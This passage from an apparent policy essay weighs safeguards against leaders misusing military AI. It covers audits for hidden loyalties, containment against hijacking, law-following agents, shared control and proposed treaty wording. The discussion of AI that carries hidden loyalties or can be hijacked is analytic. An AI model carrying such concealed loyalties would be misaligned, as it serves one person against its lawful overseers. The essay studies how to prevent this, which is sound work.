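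Davidson and colleagues propose that governments refuse to deploy systems loyal to one person, spread control of military AI among several officials, have auditors look for hidden loyalties, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) borrows from nuclear weapons safeguards and sorts them into three kinds. "Integrity of command" means a force acts only on genuine orders, which cryptography can help verify. "Containment" limits how much of the force one compromised part can reach. "Soundness of command" is a check on the orders themselves, such as a second person's approval or a refusal lower in the chain of command on narrow grounds like illegality.

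Containment might mean dividing the fleet of 10,000 drones into ten equal groups with separate keys and different software. A hacker who stole one key would then control only 1,000 drones, but the president, who lawfully commands every group, would still control all 10,000. Cryptography wouldn't help against the president, since the orders would be genuine. Only soundness of command addresses that danger, and Torges expects leaders to resist it because it restricts them and usually can't be adopted without their agreement. Nuclear practice supports this prediction. The United States takes great care to verify that a launch order comes from the president, but doesn't require anyone else to agree with it.

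*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before an agent gets any government power, somebody should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to. This would be hard to apply to a coup. In Seoul, software would have had to decide that martial law was unconstitutional while the president insisted that it wasn't. Colonel Kim's rule was much easier to follow, because he only had to notice that the pilots hadn't given a clear purpose for the flight. A machine could apply that rule too, but future plotters would learn to state a false purpose.

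Companies could also set limits by contract. Anthropic's proposed terms for the Pentagon would have kept a human in the "kill chain", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026). That person could refuse an order, unless the leader had chosen someone who would always obey. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* casts doubt on companies' ability to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how a government uses their systems.

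The declarations cover some of these safeguards much better than others.

| Proposed safeguard | Closest clause | What the clause lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No systems loyal to one person | Declaration, opening paragraph | Any mention of offices or successors |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Declaration, paragraphs F and I | Auditors from outside the defense establishment |
| Protection against hijacking | Pathways, paragraphs 11 and 17 | A duty to verify who gave an order |
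| Limits on what one compromised part can reach | Declaration, paragraph J | Any specific limit |
| Control shared among several officials | None | Everything |
| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | Declaration, paragraph B | Any duty for the system, or a person, to refuse |

Governments have endorsed clauses that help a commander keep control of a force, but hardly any that would let someone else stop the commander. This matches Torges's prediction about incentives.

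### Wording that would close the gaps

A future version could cover each of the four cases in a sentence or two and shared control in another, but there would be a serious objection to each addition.

| Gap | Possible wording | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loyalty | Military AI should take orders from the holder of an office, and stop when that person leaves it | Other states can't inspect the design |
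| Use against a legislature | States should not use military AI to prevent a legislature, court or election authority from doing its work | Interference in internal affairs |
| Shutdown of a working system | Personnel should be able to disengage a system to prevent a manifestly unlawful act, and should not face punishment if they acted reasonably | Damage to discipline and defense |
| Rival commanders | States should name in advance the body that settles rival claims, and limit systems to defense until it decides | A false claim could paralyze the armed forces |
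| One person in control | Two officials from separate institutions should approve any armed use of autonomous systems at home | Delay in an emergency |

The clause on offices would probably be the easiest to accept. It works for a president, a chancellor or a king, because it leaves each constitution to decide who holds the office and when their term ends. Other states couldn't check compliance, but that's true of most of the Declaration. An engineer or auditor inside the ministry could at least cite the clause.

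Governments would resist the clause on legislatures much more strongly. Some would say that soldiers must be able to protect a parliament under attack, but an exception for help that the parliament requests would meet that objection. The sovereignty objection is harder to meet. Supporters could try the clause first in a regional body that already has rules against coups, since its members have accepted some outside judgment of how governments take power.

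Allowing officers to switch off a working system is the riskiest addition. The word "manifestly" reduces the risk, because soldiers already know that threshold from the law on superior orders, and it wouldn't protect an officer who merely had doubts. A state could also require a second officer to confirm the shutdown where time allows. But a court might later find that sealing a parliament under a declared emergency was unlawful without being manifestly so, and the captain would then have no protection in the kind of case the clause was meant to cover.

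When commanders make rival claims to authority, the fleet should be limited to defense only if a named institution, such as a constitutional court, has certified a claim. Otherwise any general could impose that limit by claiming the presidency. This requirement shifts the pressure to the court, whose judges the president may have appointed or might arrest.

The rule on two officials applies only at home because an air-defense battery can't wait for a second signature when missiles are minutes away, while surrounding a public building is seldom that urgent. The officials have to come from separate institutions, such as the defense ministry and a parliamentary committee, because a president who could appoint and dismiss both would choose two people who always agreed.
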